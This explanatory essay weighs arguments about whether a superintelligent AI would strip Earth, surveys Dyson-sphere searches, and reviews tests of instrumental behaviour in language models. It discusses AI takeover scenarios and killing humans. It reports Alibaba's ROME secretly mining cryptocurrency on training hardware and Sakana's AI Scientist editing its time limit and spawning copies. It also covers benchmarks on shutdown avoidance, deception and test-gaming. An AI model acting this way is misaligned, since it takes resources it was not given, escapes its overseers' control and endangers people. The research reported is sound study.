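An agent that needed only 600 billion tonnes of processors could build them from a single asteroid about eight kilometres across. If it wanted far more, it could start with Mercury, the other asteroids and the sunlight that now shines into empty space. Many people conclude that an expanding superintelligence wouldn't bother with the Earth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares name the physicist Frank Tipler as one of them.

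### Plenty elsewhere

The figures seem to support him. The Earth blocks less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an agent with collectors around the Sun could leave the planet its daylight and lose almost no energy. Leaving the Earth's matter unused would be a bigger loss. The Earth has only about a 450th of the mass of the planets, but most of the rest is hydrogen and helium in the giants, and the Earth has about half the material in the four rocky planets.

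Benson-Tilsen and Soares replied that the agent can take both the Earth and everything else. For an agent that doesn't care about the Earth, they argued, Tipler's view holds only if stripping the planet takes more resources than it yields. They thought this implausible, since a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and carries about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living things.

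Burning everything alive on land would release about 1.5 × 10²² joules, equal to 24 years of humanity's present power use. That would be very valuable to an agent still confined to the Earth, but an agent with collectors around the Sun would get the same amount in 40 microseconds. It would still gain something by burning the forests, but even a very slight reason not to would outweigh the gain.

Yudkowsky made the argument about sunlight in 2024, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He compared the Sun's output to the fortune of Bernard Arnault, who owns much of the luxury-goods company LVMH and had about $170 billion. The Earth receives so small a share of the Sun's light that the same share of Arnault's fortune would be $77. Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just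 because he can afford it, and Yudkowsky expected that a superintelligence likewise wouldn't leave a gap in its collectors to let sunlight reach the Earth.

Readers pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity and would probably pay $77 to save an inhabited planet. That is true, but he would pay because he wanted the planet to survive. Yudkowsky claimed only that wealth doesn't make anyone generous towards things they don't care about. He added that if developers could make an AI care about people, the size of the Solar System would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

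### Paying for the sunlight

People might hope to buy the sunlight they need by trading with advanced agents. Economists have known since David Ricardo that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively best. Yudkowsky replied that this result assumes both countries go on existing. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work was often worth less than the hay they ate.

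A rough calculation shows that people would do badly if they had to compete with digital minds for sunlight. If people shared the Earth's sunlight equally, each would have about 21 megawatts. A digital mind as efficient as a human brain would use about 20 watts, so one person's share could run a million of them. To pay for that share, she would have to do work that the agent valued as much as the work of a million digital minds. Even if she wanted only the 10 kilowatts of sunlight needed to grow her food, her work would have to be worth as much to the agent as that of 500 digital minds.

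In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares, who wrote the theorems with Benson-Tilsen, argues that an AI able to turn a person's atoms into a better worker would gain more by doing so than by trading with that person. By his account, people keep cows partly because nobody can yet take a cow apart and build something more useful from the pieces, and they keep the remaining horses mostly because they like them.

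Soares gave another reason for an indifferent AI to kill people: they had just built one superintelligence and might build another. He thought it would be easier to take people apart than to watch them forever. Carl Shulman disagreed, arguing that a few superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with the person's own body and would need no technology that the AI wasn't using everywhere else. When a similar argument came up in another discussion, someone objected that over 10³⁶ years some genius might find a way past the guards. That seems a weak reason to kill everybody at the start, because the AI could do it later if the guards began to fail.

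### A billionth of everything

None of this helps people if the AI is completely indifferent to them. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thought complete indifference was the wrong case to worry about. In a comment on Soares's post, he estimated that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. Even a very slight preference about people, for or against, would outweigh that. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on things most of them care little about, such as the feelings of fictional characters or respect for other people's gods.

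Ryan Greenblatt developed this argument further in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He guessed that there was an 85 per cent chance that AIs which had seized power would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 70 per cent chance that they would have such a motive and it would be enough. He still expected about half of humanity to die if AIs took over, partly because they might kill people while seizing power. He called these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and the percentages are best read as his opinion.

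The meaning of "slight" depends on how an agent values things, and people disagree about that. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* pointed out that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys peaches, and doesn't spend 1 per cent of her fruit budget on apples. An agent that weighed the Earth against other uses of the same resources might likewise choose the other uses, which would be enormous. By the estimate that a two-year delay puts eight of the 20 billion reachable galaxies out of reach, a one-month delay loses a third of a galaxy, or about 40 billion stars.

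Another reader's example shows how this affects an AI that cares about people. Suppose the AI loses one point for every living person it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it can use. Killing eight billion people would then lose it as many points as giving up eight million stars. If a month's delay loses 40 billion stars, the AI would kill everyone rather than wait ten minutes, although the reader thought it would slow its expansion to save them.

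Greenblatt replied that by caring he meant being willing to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, however large they turned out to be. An agent willing to give up a billionth could wait about five years, which would lose it 20 galaxies, a billionth of those it could reach. He thought people often care in this way, since even most people close to utilitarianism wouldn't kill everyone on Earth for an extra galaxy. The readers who disagreed thought a mind trained to pursue goals efficiently would be unlikely to keep caring in this way.

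The argument that an agent would spare the Earth because it would give up so little by doing so works if the agent sets aside a share of its resources, or if it regards killing people as something it mustn't do. The argument mostly fails if the agent adds up the value of everything it could build. Adding up value this way is also what makes an agent want to convert galaxies, so the agents most likely to want the Earth's matter are also the least likely to be swayed by how little they would lose by leaving it.

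### Where the concern would come from

Soares thought that getting an AI to care about people even slightly would be almost as hard as getting it to care about them properly. Christiano replied that humans are the only example of an intelligent species, and they do care a little about weaker creatures, although evolution did not specifically select for that. Minds with many different, messy desires have many chances for one of those desires to be kind. An AI trained on human writing and rewarded for treating people well might have more such chances.

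One example is weak evidence, but it counts against near-certainty that an AI would have no kindness at all. Soares had a better objection, that the AI's concern has to be of the right kind. He imagined an AI that devotes a trillionth of its resources to granting people's wishes, so that only the most careful wishers survive. People who wanted to preserve nature might also end the suffering of wild animals, and the result might not be recognisable as nature. An AI with a similar attitude towards people might keep something that resembled humanity and improve it until nobody now alive would regard it as human.

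An AI that cared nothing for people might still spare them to please somebody else. It might expect to meet aliens who would give it something in return for keeping humans alive, or it might suspect that its victory is a simulation run by somebody who wants to see how it treats the defeated. If it puts the chance of a simulation at one in a billion, and thinks the observer would reward mercy with a tenth of a universe, the expected reward is a ten-billionth of a universe, about six times the loss from a month's delay.

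Some of these bargains are called acausal trade, because the parties never meet and each has to reason about what the other would do. Soares distrusts them. One difficulty is that another imagined observer might reward the opposite, and a participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested that many buyers might prefer people frozen or copied to people living freely. In the same discussion, Greenblatt estimated that if AIs took such trade seriously and nobody offered more for some other outcome, there was about a 75 per cent chance that it would give them sufficient reason to keep people alive. He put the chance that they would care enough on their own account at about 35 per cent.

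### People, planet and daylight

"Sparing the Earth" can mean several things, and the cheaper ones leave less of it. Redwood Research's notes put them in order:

| What survives | What the agent could still do | Greenblatt's guess at the share of its resources |
|---|---|---|
| People as digital minds | Take the Earth apart | About a trillionth, perhaps less |
| People in their own bodies, in shelters | Boil the oceans and use up other living things | Somewhere in between |
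| The Earth, with its living things | Use the rest of the Solar System | Probably less than a billionth |

An agent with a very weak motive would probably choose an option near the top of the table. Many people would regard the first option as death, and Greenblatt counted it as death if the person would object to it even after careful thought.

The Earth could keep its daylight and still become uninhabitable. If the agent put a complete shell of collectors just outside the Earth's orbit, the shell would settle at about 120 °C and bake the planet, however much sunlight reached it. Collectors inside the Earth's orbit could leave a gap for the light, but even if the agent let the light through, it could still dig up the ground for metals.

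An agent that plans to expand to other galaxies would lose less than a billionth of one star's output by leaving Earth its sunlight, but it would lose 40 billion stars by delaying its expansion for a month. Christiano therefore thought people were much more likely to die from the by-products of rapid industry on Earth than from collectors around the Sun.

The main by-product would be heat. If machines on Earth gave off 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, about 60 times humanity's present power use and 1 per cent of the sunlight the planet absorbs, the Earth would eventually warm by around two degrees. If they gave off as much heat as the planet absorbs from the Sun, it would warm by about 50 degrees, and nobody would survive outdoors.

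An agent that kept within the 1 per cent limit would grow more slowly at first, but perhaps only slightly. A month at that power would supply enough energy to lift 50 billion tonnes out of Earth's gravity. Even if 99 per cent of the energy were wasted, the rest would lift half a billion tonnes, as much as three months of the world's steel production, and the factories built from it could grow in space without heating the Earth. This makes Christiano's guess of a month's delay, rather than a year's, seem reasonable. He thought that people who expect very fast progress, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, should expect a delay of hours or days.

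A delay also matters more to an impatient agent. If it discounted the future by 10 per cent a year, a month's delay would reduce the value of its plans by nearly 1 per cent, far more than a very weak motive could outweigh. Greenblatt noted, as a partial consolation, that impatient AIs would have less reason to attempt a takeover and more reason to accept a deal with people.

### A month's head start

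The calculation changes if the agent has rivals. Starting a month late would lose humanity's successors as a whole only a trivial fraction of the universe, but a successor that started a month before the others might end up with nearly all of it. Christiano considered such competition the most likely reason for people to die after an AI takeover. AIs at war with each other might strip the Earth to gain a few days, even if they would all prefer to leave it alone.

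A head start matters more the faster the rivals are growing. If their industry doubles every year, an AI that begins a month early stays about 6 per cent larger than the others, a gap they might be able to close in other ways. If industry doubles every week, the early AI stays about 20 times larger. Rivals from the same planet would also be heading for the same stars, so the early one might reach every star first.

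A small permanent handicap does much less harm than a delay at the start. If a considerate AI always used enough resources on people to reduce its growth from 10 per cent a year to 9.9 per cent, it would take about 760 years to fall to half the size of an inconsiderate rival. By then, both would have grown more than 10³¹-fold, and they would have run out of nearby stars long before. A considerate AI could therefore survive a good deal of competition if it gave people a small share of its resources each year, but it may not if it had to wait at the start.

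### Those who keep going

Rivalry also weakens the argument that most agents would be content with little, because a single agent that keeps expanding could end up with almost all the planets. Suppose a thousand agents each own one planet, and 999 of them want nothing more. The last one doubles its holdings every century. After ten centuries it has 1,024 planets, more than all the others together, and after twenty it has over a million, or 99.9 per cent of the total.

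MIRI's essay applies this to AI companies. If an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another. An easygoing AI that couldn't solve hard problems would make less money than a persistent one, so developers would keep making AIs more persistent, and if one company stopped, its competitors wouldn't. This is a good reason to expect persistence but a weaker one to expect unlimited ambition, because a developer would also call an AI a failure if it seized a power station, and would try to train the next one not to. Yudkowsky doubted that this training would hold once the AI was clever enough to reflect on it.

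In his 1998 paper *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson analyzed how selection would act on space colonists. Nobody can overtake a colonist travelling at close to the speed of light, so those who spread fastest eventually end up occupying the frontier, and what most colonists want makes little difference there.

Hanson's colonists wouldn't obviously build computronium. At the frontier, each group does best by spending whatever it finds on launching the next wave, so it would turn a star into probes and fuel, with only as much computing as the probes needed. A colonist would fill a star system with processors after it stopped competing to expand, or behind the frontier, where colonists compete to hold territory. Selection is therefore a much better argument that agents would use up planets and stars than that they would turn them into computers.

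It is also unclear whether selection favours agents that want only to spread. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked in a 2025 talk whether goodness can compete with value systems aimed only at getting more. An agent that wants happy lives can copy the strategy of one that wants only to spread, and make the happy lives once it has the stars. Shulman argued in 2012 that this would put it at very little disadvantage. An agent that wants to keep the Earth as it is can't do the same, because using up the planet would destroy what it wants to keep.

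### What could hold a race back

Superintelligent rivals ought to see that a race wastes resources, and might agree to divide the stars instead. One participant in the debate accepted this but asked how many generations of AIs would compete before any were good enough at making such agreements. By then, competition might have worn away the earliest AIs' slight concern for people.

An agreement is easier to keep if each side can check on the other. Large projects in space are hard to hide because a machine that uses a star's light must give off waste heat. Building up in secret would be easier on Earth, in the early months when a head start matters most.

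Even a successful agreement between AIs might leave people out. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* suggested that several AIs could divide up the universe, and everything worth taking from the Earth, without including humanity in the negotiations. Another pointed out that European empires fought each other constantly and still conquered much of the world. Others asked why AIs would find it easier to make deals with each other than with people, especially if people had AIs of their own. Deals with people might be just as easy while people still controlled something the AIs needed.

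Good defences would also weaken the pressure to expand, because a small agent that could hold its own star against a much larger one could stop growing and still be safe. Distance helps the defender, since an attacker has to send everything across light-years, and a defender about to lose could wreck whatever the attacker had come for. But attackers have an advantage against anything that can't move. A one-kilogram object arriving at half the speed of light carries as much energy as three million tonnes of TNT. A swarm of small machines could scatter to avoid such an attack, unlike the Earth, so strong defences might protect an AI that is content to stop growing very well while doing little for a planet full of people.

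A singleton doesn't have to race. Soares expected one AI to gain a decisive lead quickly, which would make any fight over resources short. Distant aliens would give the winner little reason to hurry. If two civilisations spread towards each other at half the speed of light, and one starts a month late, the place where they meet moves by only about a light-week. A singleton could therefore wait for the sake of the Earth and lose almost nothing to outsiders. Without pressure from rivals, its treatment of the Earth would depend on what it wanted.

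### Data centres today

Competition already leads companies to build more computing machinery than they might without rivals. In July 2024, Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company Alphabet, told investors that the risk of investing too little in AI was much greater than the risk of investing too much. Customer demand also contributes to the growth, and it is hard to tell how much comes from each.

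The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's total. Their consumption had grown about 12 per cent a year for five years, and the agency expected it to reach about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. The 2024 figure averages 47 gigawatts, or one part in 3.6 million of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The 2030 forecast would be one part in 1.6 million.

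If data centres kept growing at the forecast rate of about 15 per cent a year, they would use as much power as all that sunlight in about 110 years, and their heat would warm the planet by two degrees after about 75. Growth at that rate is unlikely to last that long, because it depends on customers, power stations and permits, any of which can run out. But a company that stopped building to protect the planet would slow total growth very little if its competitors took its customers. MIRI's essay therefore proposes an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere, since an agreement among only some developers would leave the rest to carry on.

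## What has been observed in the sky and in present AI systems

Data centres turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. A computer running on the whole output of a star would do the same, so astronomers could in principle detect that heat from many light-years away. They have not found a convincing example. The other evidence comes from AI systems on Earth, which researchers can test to see whether they try to acquire resources that nobody told them to get.

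### Why a star that powers computers would glow

A computer takes in electricity or light and gives out the same amount of energy as heat. If collectors surrounded the Sun and ran processors on its light, the machinery would have to shed the Sun's entire output or keep getting hotter. In empty space, it could shed that heat only by radiating it.

Machinery that collected a star's light would radiate the energy away at longer wavelengths. The Sun's surface is at about 5,800 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) and shines most strongly at 0.5 micrometres, in visible light. Machinery at 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, would radiate most strongly at about 10 micrometres, in the mid-infrared. A distant astronomer would see a star that was too dim in visible light and too bright in the infrared. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested looking for such stars, and astronomers now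 call the collectors a Dyson sphere, even when they cover only part of the star.

An agent might prefer colder machinery, since erasing a bit takes less energy at a lower temperature. Robert Bradbury's design, the matrioshka brain, has shells of processors nested like Russian dolls, each running on heat from the one inside it. But the outermost shell has to radiate as much power as the star produces, and cold surfaces radiate very little. At 100 kelvin it would need 81 times the area it needs at 300 kelvin, and the agent could erase only about three times as many bits, so an agent short of matter would probably choose a warmer shell.

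Even a clear detection wouldn't prove that an agent had built computers, because factories and habitats would give off the same heat. Some kinds of conversion would also be nearly impossible to see this way:

- A planet of processors running on the light that reaches it would absorb far too little of its star's output to notice.
- An agent that took a star apart and burned its hydrogen 1,000 times more slowly would glow a thousandth as brightly.
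- An agent that was waiting for a colder universe would hardly glow at all.

So infrared searches test whether anyone is using starlight about as fast as the stars produce it. They say nothing about planets.

### A hundred thousand galaxies

A galaxy would look abnormal if an agent had enclosed most of its stars. Astronomers call a civilisation that uses the power of an entire galaxy Type III, after a scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014) described how to use infrared brightness to calculate an upper limit on such a civilisation's power use. It used data from WISE, a NASA space telescope that mapped the whole sky in the infrared. An initial search of the WISE catalogue showed that Type III civilisations are very rare in the nearby universe.

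Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in the third paper of the Ĝ series, examined about 100,000 galaxies and, after checking the images by eye, picked out 563 that were unusually red in the infrared. None of the galaxies was turning more than 85 per cent of its starlight into mid-infrared heat. Fifty were bright enough in the infrared to be turning more than half of their starlight into heat, but dust is a natural explanation for those. It absorbs starlight and re-emits it as infrared radiation, just as collectors would, and some galaxies are extremely dusty.

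Finding no almost completely converted galaxies among 100,000 means, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about one galaxy in 33,000 is in that state. The result is strong for nearly complete conversion but weak for anything less, because a galaxy with a tenth of its stars enclosed would look like an ordinary galaxy with a bit more dust.

### Five million nearby stars

Single stars are easier to check for partial coverage, because astronomers know quite precisely how bright an ordinary star should be at each wavelength. In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) combined data from WISE, the near-infrared survey 2MASS, and Gaia, a European satellite that measures the distances of stars. They calculated how 265 ordinary stars would look if Dyson spheres at 100 to 700 kelvin covered at least a tenth of each star, which gave them 220,745 models to compare with real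 stars.

| Step | Stars left |
|---|---|
| Within about 1,000 light-years, with data from all three surveys | About 5 million |
| Detected at both 12 and 22 micrometres | About 320,000 |
| Brightness close to one of the models | 11,243 |
| Not inside a glowing cloud, according to an image classifier | 5,732 |
| No sign of youth, a companion star or a smeared image | 5,137 |
| Clear signal at both wavelengths | 368 |
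| Nothing visibly wrong when inspected by eye | 7 |

In the last step, 328 of the 368 turned out to be blends, in which light from another object had mixed with the star's, so the seven that remained might be blends too. All seven are red dwarfs, which are small and dim. The best-fitting models had spheres covering between 3 and 16 per cent of the star. Warm dust could produce the same excess, but astronomers have very rarely found dust discs around red dwarfs, and never any as bright as these would have to be. Suazo and colleagues also estimated that about two stars in their sample would by chance lie in front of a distant galaxy of the right colour. They wrote that it was "definitely premature" to conclude that the heat came from Dyson spheres.

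Chance alignment with background galaxies now looks like the best explanation for most of the seven Dyson sphere candidates. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024), in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, found radio sources close to candidates A, B and G. They proposed that the infrared light came from dusty galaxies behind the stars, and that such galaxies were common enough to account for all seven candidates. Their estimate of the number of galaxies per patch of sky was about 25 times the one Suazo and colleagues had used, though the two groups weren't counting quite the same kind of galaxy.

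Candidate G was the easiest to settle. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2025), in *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos*, observed it with two networks of linked radio telescopes. The radio source resolved into three compact parts. One of them, more than five arcseconds from the star (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), was so intense that it had to be a galaxy with a feeding black hole. In the WISE images, the shorter wavelengths came from the star's position and the longer ones from near the galaxy. WISE blurs together anything within about 6 to 12 arcseconds, so the catalogue had attributed the galaxy's heat to the star.

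In July 2026, *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to the six other candidates and three that the Hephaistos group had added later. The team, which included Erik Zackrisson and Andreas Korn, who had worked on the original list, compared each star's position with the centre of its infrared glow and looked through deeper images for faint neighbours. B and C have significant contamination, the evidence of contamination for A is suggestive, and E, F, H and J show marginal signs. Only D and I show no obvious contamination, but they could still be contaminated, because a galaxy almost exactly behind a star would not measurably shift the centre of the glow.

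### What an empty sky rules out

If one galaxy in 1,000 had produced an advanced agent long enough ago for it to have spread, and half of those agents had converted nearly all their galaxy's stars, Griffith and colleagues should have found about 50 such galaxies. They found none. Either advanced agents are much rarer than that, or they hardly ever convert whole galaxies. The search limits only the product of the two rates, so it doesn't show which one is small.

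How much the search should lower someone's confidence that advanced agents convert stars depends on how common they thought such agents were. Suppose someone gives even odds to the agents being common (in one galaxy in 1,000) or extremely rare, and even odds to their usually converting stars or never doing so. The search all but eliminates one of the four combinations, that agents are common and usually convert stars. The other three stay equally likely, so the person's confidence that agents convert stars drops from 50 to 33 per cent. If they had given only a 10 per cent chance to agents being common, it would drop to 47 per cent.

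Nobody has good grounds for a particular starting estimate of how many civilizations exist. In 2018 Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued that scientists know so little about how life begins that there is a substantial chance nobody else exists in the observable universe. If they are right, an empty sky is roughly what we should expect, whatever advanced agents want.

The Sun's survival is poor evidence about how often converters arise. Probes travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light would cross the Milky Way in about ten million years, less than a thousandth of its age, so a single converter that started 100 million years ago almost anywhere in the galaxy would have had time to reach the Sun. The Sun is still shining, so apparently there wasn't one, but if there had been, nobody would be here to notice. Distant galaxies don't have this problem, because their converters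 would not have reached us yet unless they move very fast.

### Civilisations that arrive just behind their light

A civilisation that begins 100 million light-years away becomes visible on Earth after 100 million years. If it expands at half the speed of light, people could watch it coming for another 100 million years before it arrives. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, it arrives only about a million years after it becomes visible.

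The same effect applies to any number of expanding civilisations. Suppose they begin at random times and places in a universe that isn't itself expanding. Of those whose light has reached Earth, the share that have not yet arrived themselves is 1 − *v*³, where *v* is their speed as a fraction of the speed of light. That share is 87.5 per cent at half the speed of light and 3 per cent at 99 per cent of it. Observers whom no civilisation has yet reached would therefore expect to see about 29 times fewer of the faster ones.

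Robin Hanson and three colleagues built a model on this idea in 2021. They call civilisations "grabby" if they expand, change the look of the space they occupy and keep others from arising there. Their argument that grabby civilisations exist starts from the fact that humans appeared early in the universe's history. Suppose evolution has to get through six very unlikely steps to produce anything like people. A planet that stays habitable ten times as long then has about a million times the chance of producing them, and small stars can burn for trillions of years. Most advanced life should therefore appear far in the future, yet humans appeared less than 14 billion years after the Big Bang. Hanson and his colleagues' explanation is that grabby civilisations will eventually fill the universe, so any species that evolves on its own has to do so before they arrive.

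"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that grabby civilisations, which expand quickly and visibly change the space they occupy, already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and that humanity's descendants could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years. Each would eventually control roughly 100,000 to 30 million galaxies. If so, a sample of 100,000 galaxies would contain at most about one place where such a civilisation began, and finding no sign of one there isn't surprising.

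The model by Hanson and his colleagues shows that an empty sky is compatible with a great deal of matter being converted into computers. It isn't independent evidence for that conversion, because they inferred the expansion speed from the fact that nobody has seen an expanding civilisation. Their argument that humans appeared early is also open to doubt. Humans weren't especially early if planets around small stars rarely stay habitable for long and intelligent life required fewer than three unlikely steps.

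The model is also compatible with most agents being content with a single planet, because a few converters would be enough to do all the spreading. Hanson and his colleagues calculated that for even one other quiet civilisation ever to have been active in the Milky Way, no more than about one quiet civilisation in 10,000 could have turned grabby.

### Tests of what language models say they would do

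Unlike astronomers, AI researchers can rerun the systems they study. In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues introduced a benchmark called InstrumentalEval after a language model they had told to make money tried to copy itself. Its 76 tasks fall into six groups: avoiding shutdown, hacking into computers, running copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to share its makers' aims, and deceiving people. A model reads a scenario and writes what it would do, and another model grades the answer.

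In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (October 2026), Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson used the benchmark to follow one model through its training. They chose OLMo-3-7B-Think because its developers had released copies saved at many points during training. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then learned from pairs of answers in which one was marked as better. In the last stage, it was rewarded when a program confirmed that its answer to a problem, for example in mathematics or coding, was right. That stage is the closest to the training that Omohundro's argument would make one worry about, because it pushes the model directly towards an objective.

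GPT-4o gave each answer a score from 0 to 1, and Alparslan and colleagues counted scores of 0.5 or more as instrumental behaviour. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the same answers as a check:

| Point in training | Answers counted as instrumental | Cases where the two graders agreed |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0 per cent | 75.0 per cent |
| After learning from preferences | 38.2 per cent | 64.5 per cent |
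| Step 200 of the reward stage | 46.1 per cent | 55.3 per cent |
| Step 800 | 22.4 per cent | 77.6 per cent |
| Final model | 11.8 per cent | 88.2 per cent |

The fall from first to last is probably real. Between the two points, 13 answers changed from instrumental to harmless and only 3 changed the other way. A split this uneven would happen about 2 per cent of the time if training had made no difference. The score of a 32-billion-parameter version of the model also fell, from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent, though it was higher than the small model's at both points. The peak is much less certain, since the two graders agreed there only slightly more often than they would by chance.

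More optimisation didn't steadily produce more talk of self-preservation and deception. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that training towards any objective makes a system seek power. It is weaker evidence about the careful version, because extra servers or protection from shutdown would not have helped the model solve its problem, so the reward gave it no reason to learn to want them. Training on long projects, where more computing does help, might give a different result. Alparslan and colleagues also warned that the model might have become less likely to voice such reasoning without losing whatever produced it.

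None of the six groups is directly about acquiring resources, although self-copying and hacking come close. Some of the prompts also strongly encourage a bad answer. In one, the model is organising a climate conference that some sceptics plan to attend, and it is asked to include steps "that humans may not immediately notice". A model that suggests something underhand may only be giving the answer the prompt seems to call for. Alparslan and colleagues labelled 41 of the 76 prompts as harmful in tone and found that differences in framing explained about 15 per cent of the variation in scores.

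### Holding a level steady

Another way to test a model is to give it a target amount and check whether it stops there. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) did this with two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, running each model ten times on every task for 100 steps per run. In the simplest task, the model had to keep a randomly drifting number near a target, like keeping a patient's blood sugar in range. At each step, the model chose how much to add and earned one point per unit added. Whenever the number was more than 10 away from the target, the model lost 10 points per step for every unit of the gap.

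Both models mostly managed this. Pihlakas and Kuriakose then gave them two numbers to keep steady, each with its own target. The numbers didn't affect each other, so the task was the same as doing the first one twice. But the models often kept one number steady and let the other grow far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini acted appropriately for 41 steps, then kept adding to the second number, which finished 227 above its target. In another, it added more and more, up to 325 at a time, and finished nearly 11,000 above target.

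A maximiser would never have done this, although it looks like the behaviour of a machine that can't get enough of something. At the step where the model added 325 units, it gained 325 points and lost nearly 110,000. It would have done better by adding nothing, and it was shown the scores it was losing at every step. One explanation Pihlakas and Kuriakose consider is that the model was copying its own recent moves instead of following the instructions. They also suggest that training may leave models with a habit of increasing numbers when in doubt.

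In another task, the models had to increase two totals at once. Each extra unit was worth less than the last, and a penalty applied as the gap between the totals grew. Both models tended to increase only one total. Telling them to keep the totals balanced helped, but some runs still failed.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose found these patterns by reading the logs and didn't report how often each one occurred. Some runs went well from beginning to end. The models are also far behind the best ones available in 2026, which might pass easily. Still, the experiment shows that a system can fail to stop for reasons that have nothing to do with wanting more, a possibility that the arguments about finished goals, including Bostrom's, mostly leave out. A future agent stuck in such a loop with access to real factories could use up a lot of matter. It would probably not do so very cleverly, though, and people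 might find it much easier to stop than an agent that had planned to use up the matter.

### Agents that have taken computing power

The clearest documented case comes from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. *Let It Flow*, a technical report by one of its teams from the end of 2025, describes an incident during the training of ROME, a model built to carry out tasks on a computer by itself. The company's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, and the team traced it to the model. ROME had opened a concealed connection to an outside machine and used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. The team reported that no prompt had asked for either.

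The developer confirmed that its agent had diverted computing power from its assigned job, and attributed this to the use of tools under trial-and-error training. The account is brief and doesn't show what the model was trying to achieve. Mining cryptocurrency turns computing power into money, which is useful for almost any goal, so this could be an example of instrumental convergence. It could also be imitation, since people who break into servers very often use them for mining, and a model trained on many accounts of hacked servers might do the same without any plan for the money.

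An earlier case is easier to interpret. In August 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI reported that its AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning experiments, tried to edit the code to extend a time limit when its experiments ran too slowly, though it was supposed to make them faster. In another run it wrote a program that kept starting new copies of itself. Extending the limit is what we would expect from the argument from usefulness, since more computing time would have helped the system finish, but it tried to get only a particular amount more, for a particular experiment.

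Two incidents can show that something happens, but not how often. Developers run enormous numbers of agents and are more likely to publish strange cases than ordinary ones. They may also miss some strange cases or not disclose them.

### From short tests to planets

The conversion claim is about agents that could take a planet apart with little effort and expect not to be stopped. For present models, seizing resources is hard, usually fails, and leads people to retrain them. A model with modest goals would therefore behave well in these tests, but so would one with ambitious goals that understands its situation, so good behaviour is little evidence of which kind is being tested. A capable model might also recognise a test and adjust its answers.

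InstrumentalEval has only 76 tasks, so a model that gave no worrying answers on any of them could still give one up to about 4 per cent of the time in similar situations. An agent running a star system for a million years would face a great many situations, most of them unlike anything in its training.

The tests are more useful for the narrower question of whether training produces systems that act like expected-utility maximisers. So far, it doesn't seem to do so reliably. OLMo-3's answers changed with the stage of training and with the grader, and GPT-4o mini gave up points it could easily have kept. Omohundro would reply that an agent able to redesign itself would remove such inconsistencies, and none of these systems had the chance to try. The experiments also didn't put a model in the situation Bostrom described, where its task is finished and it can use a large supply of idle machines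 at no loss. Researchers could test this today by giving an agent a proof it had already checked, offering it unlimited extra servers, and counting how many it took.
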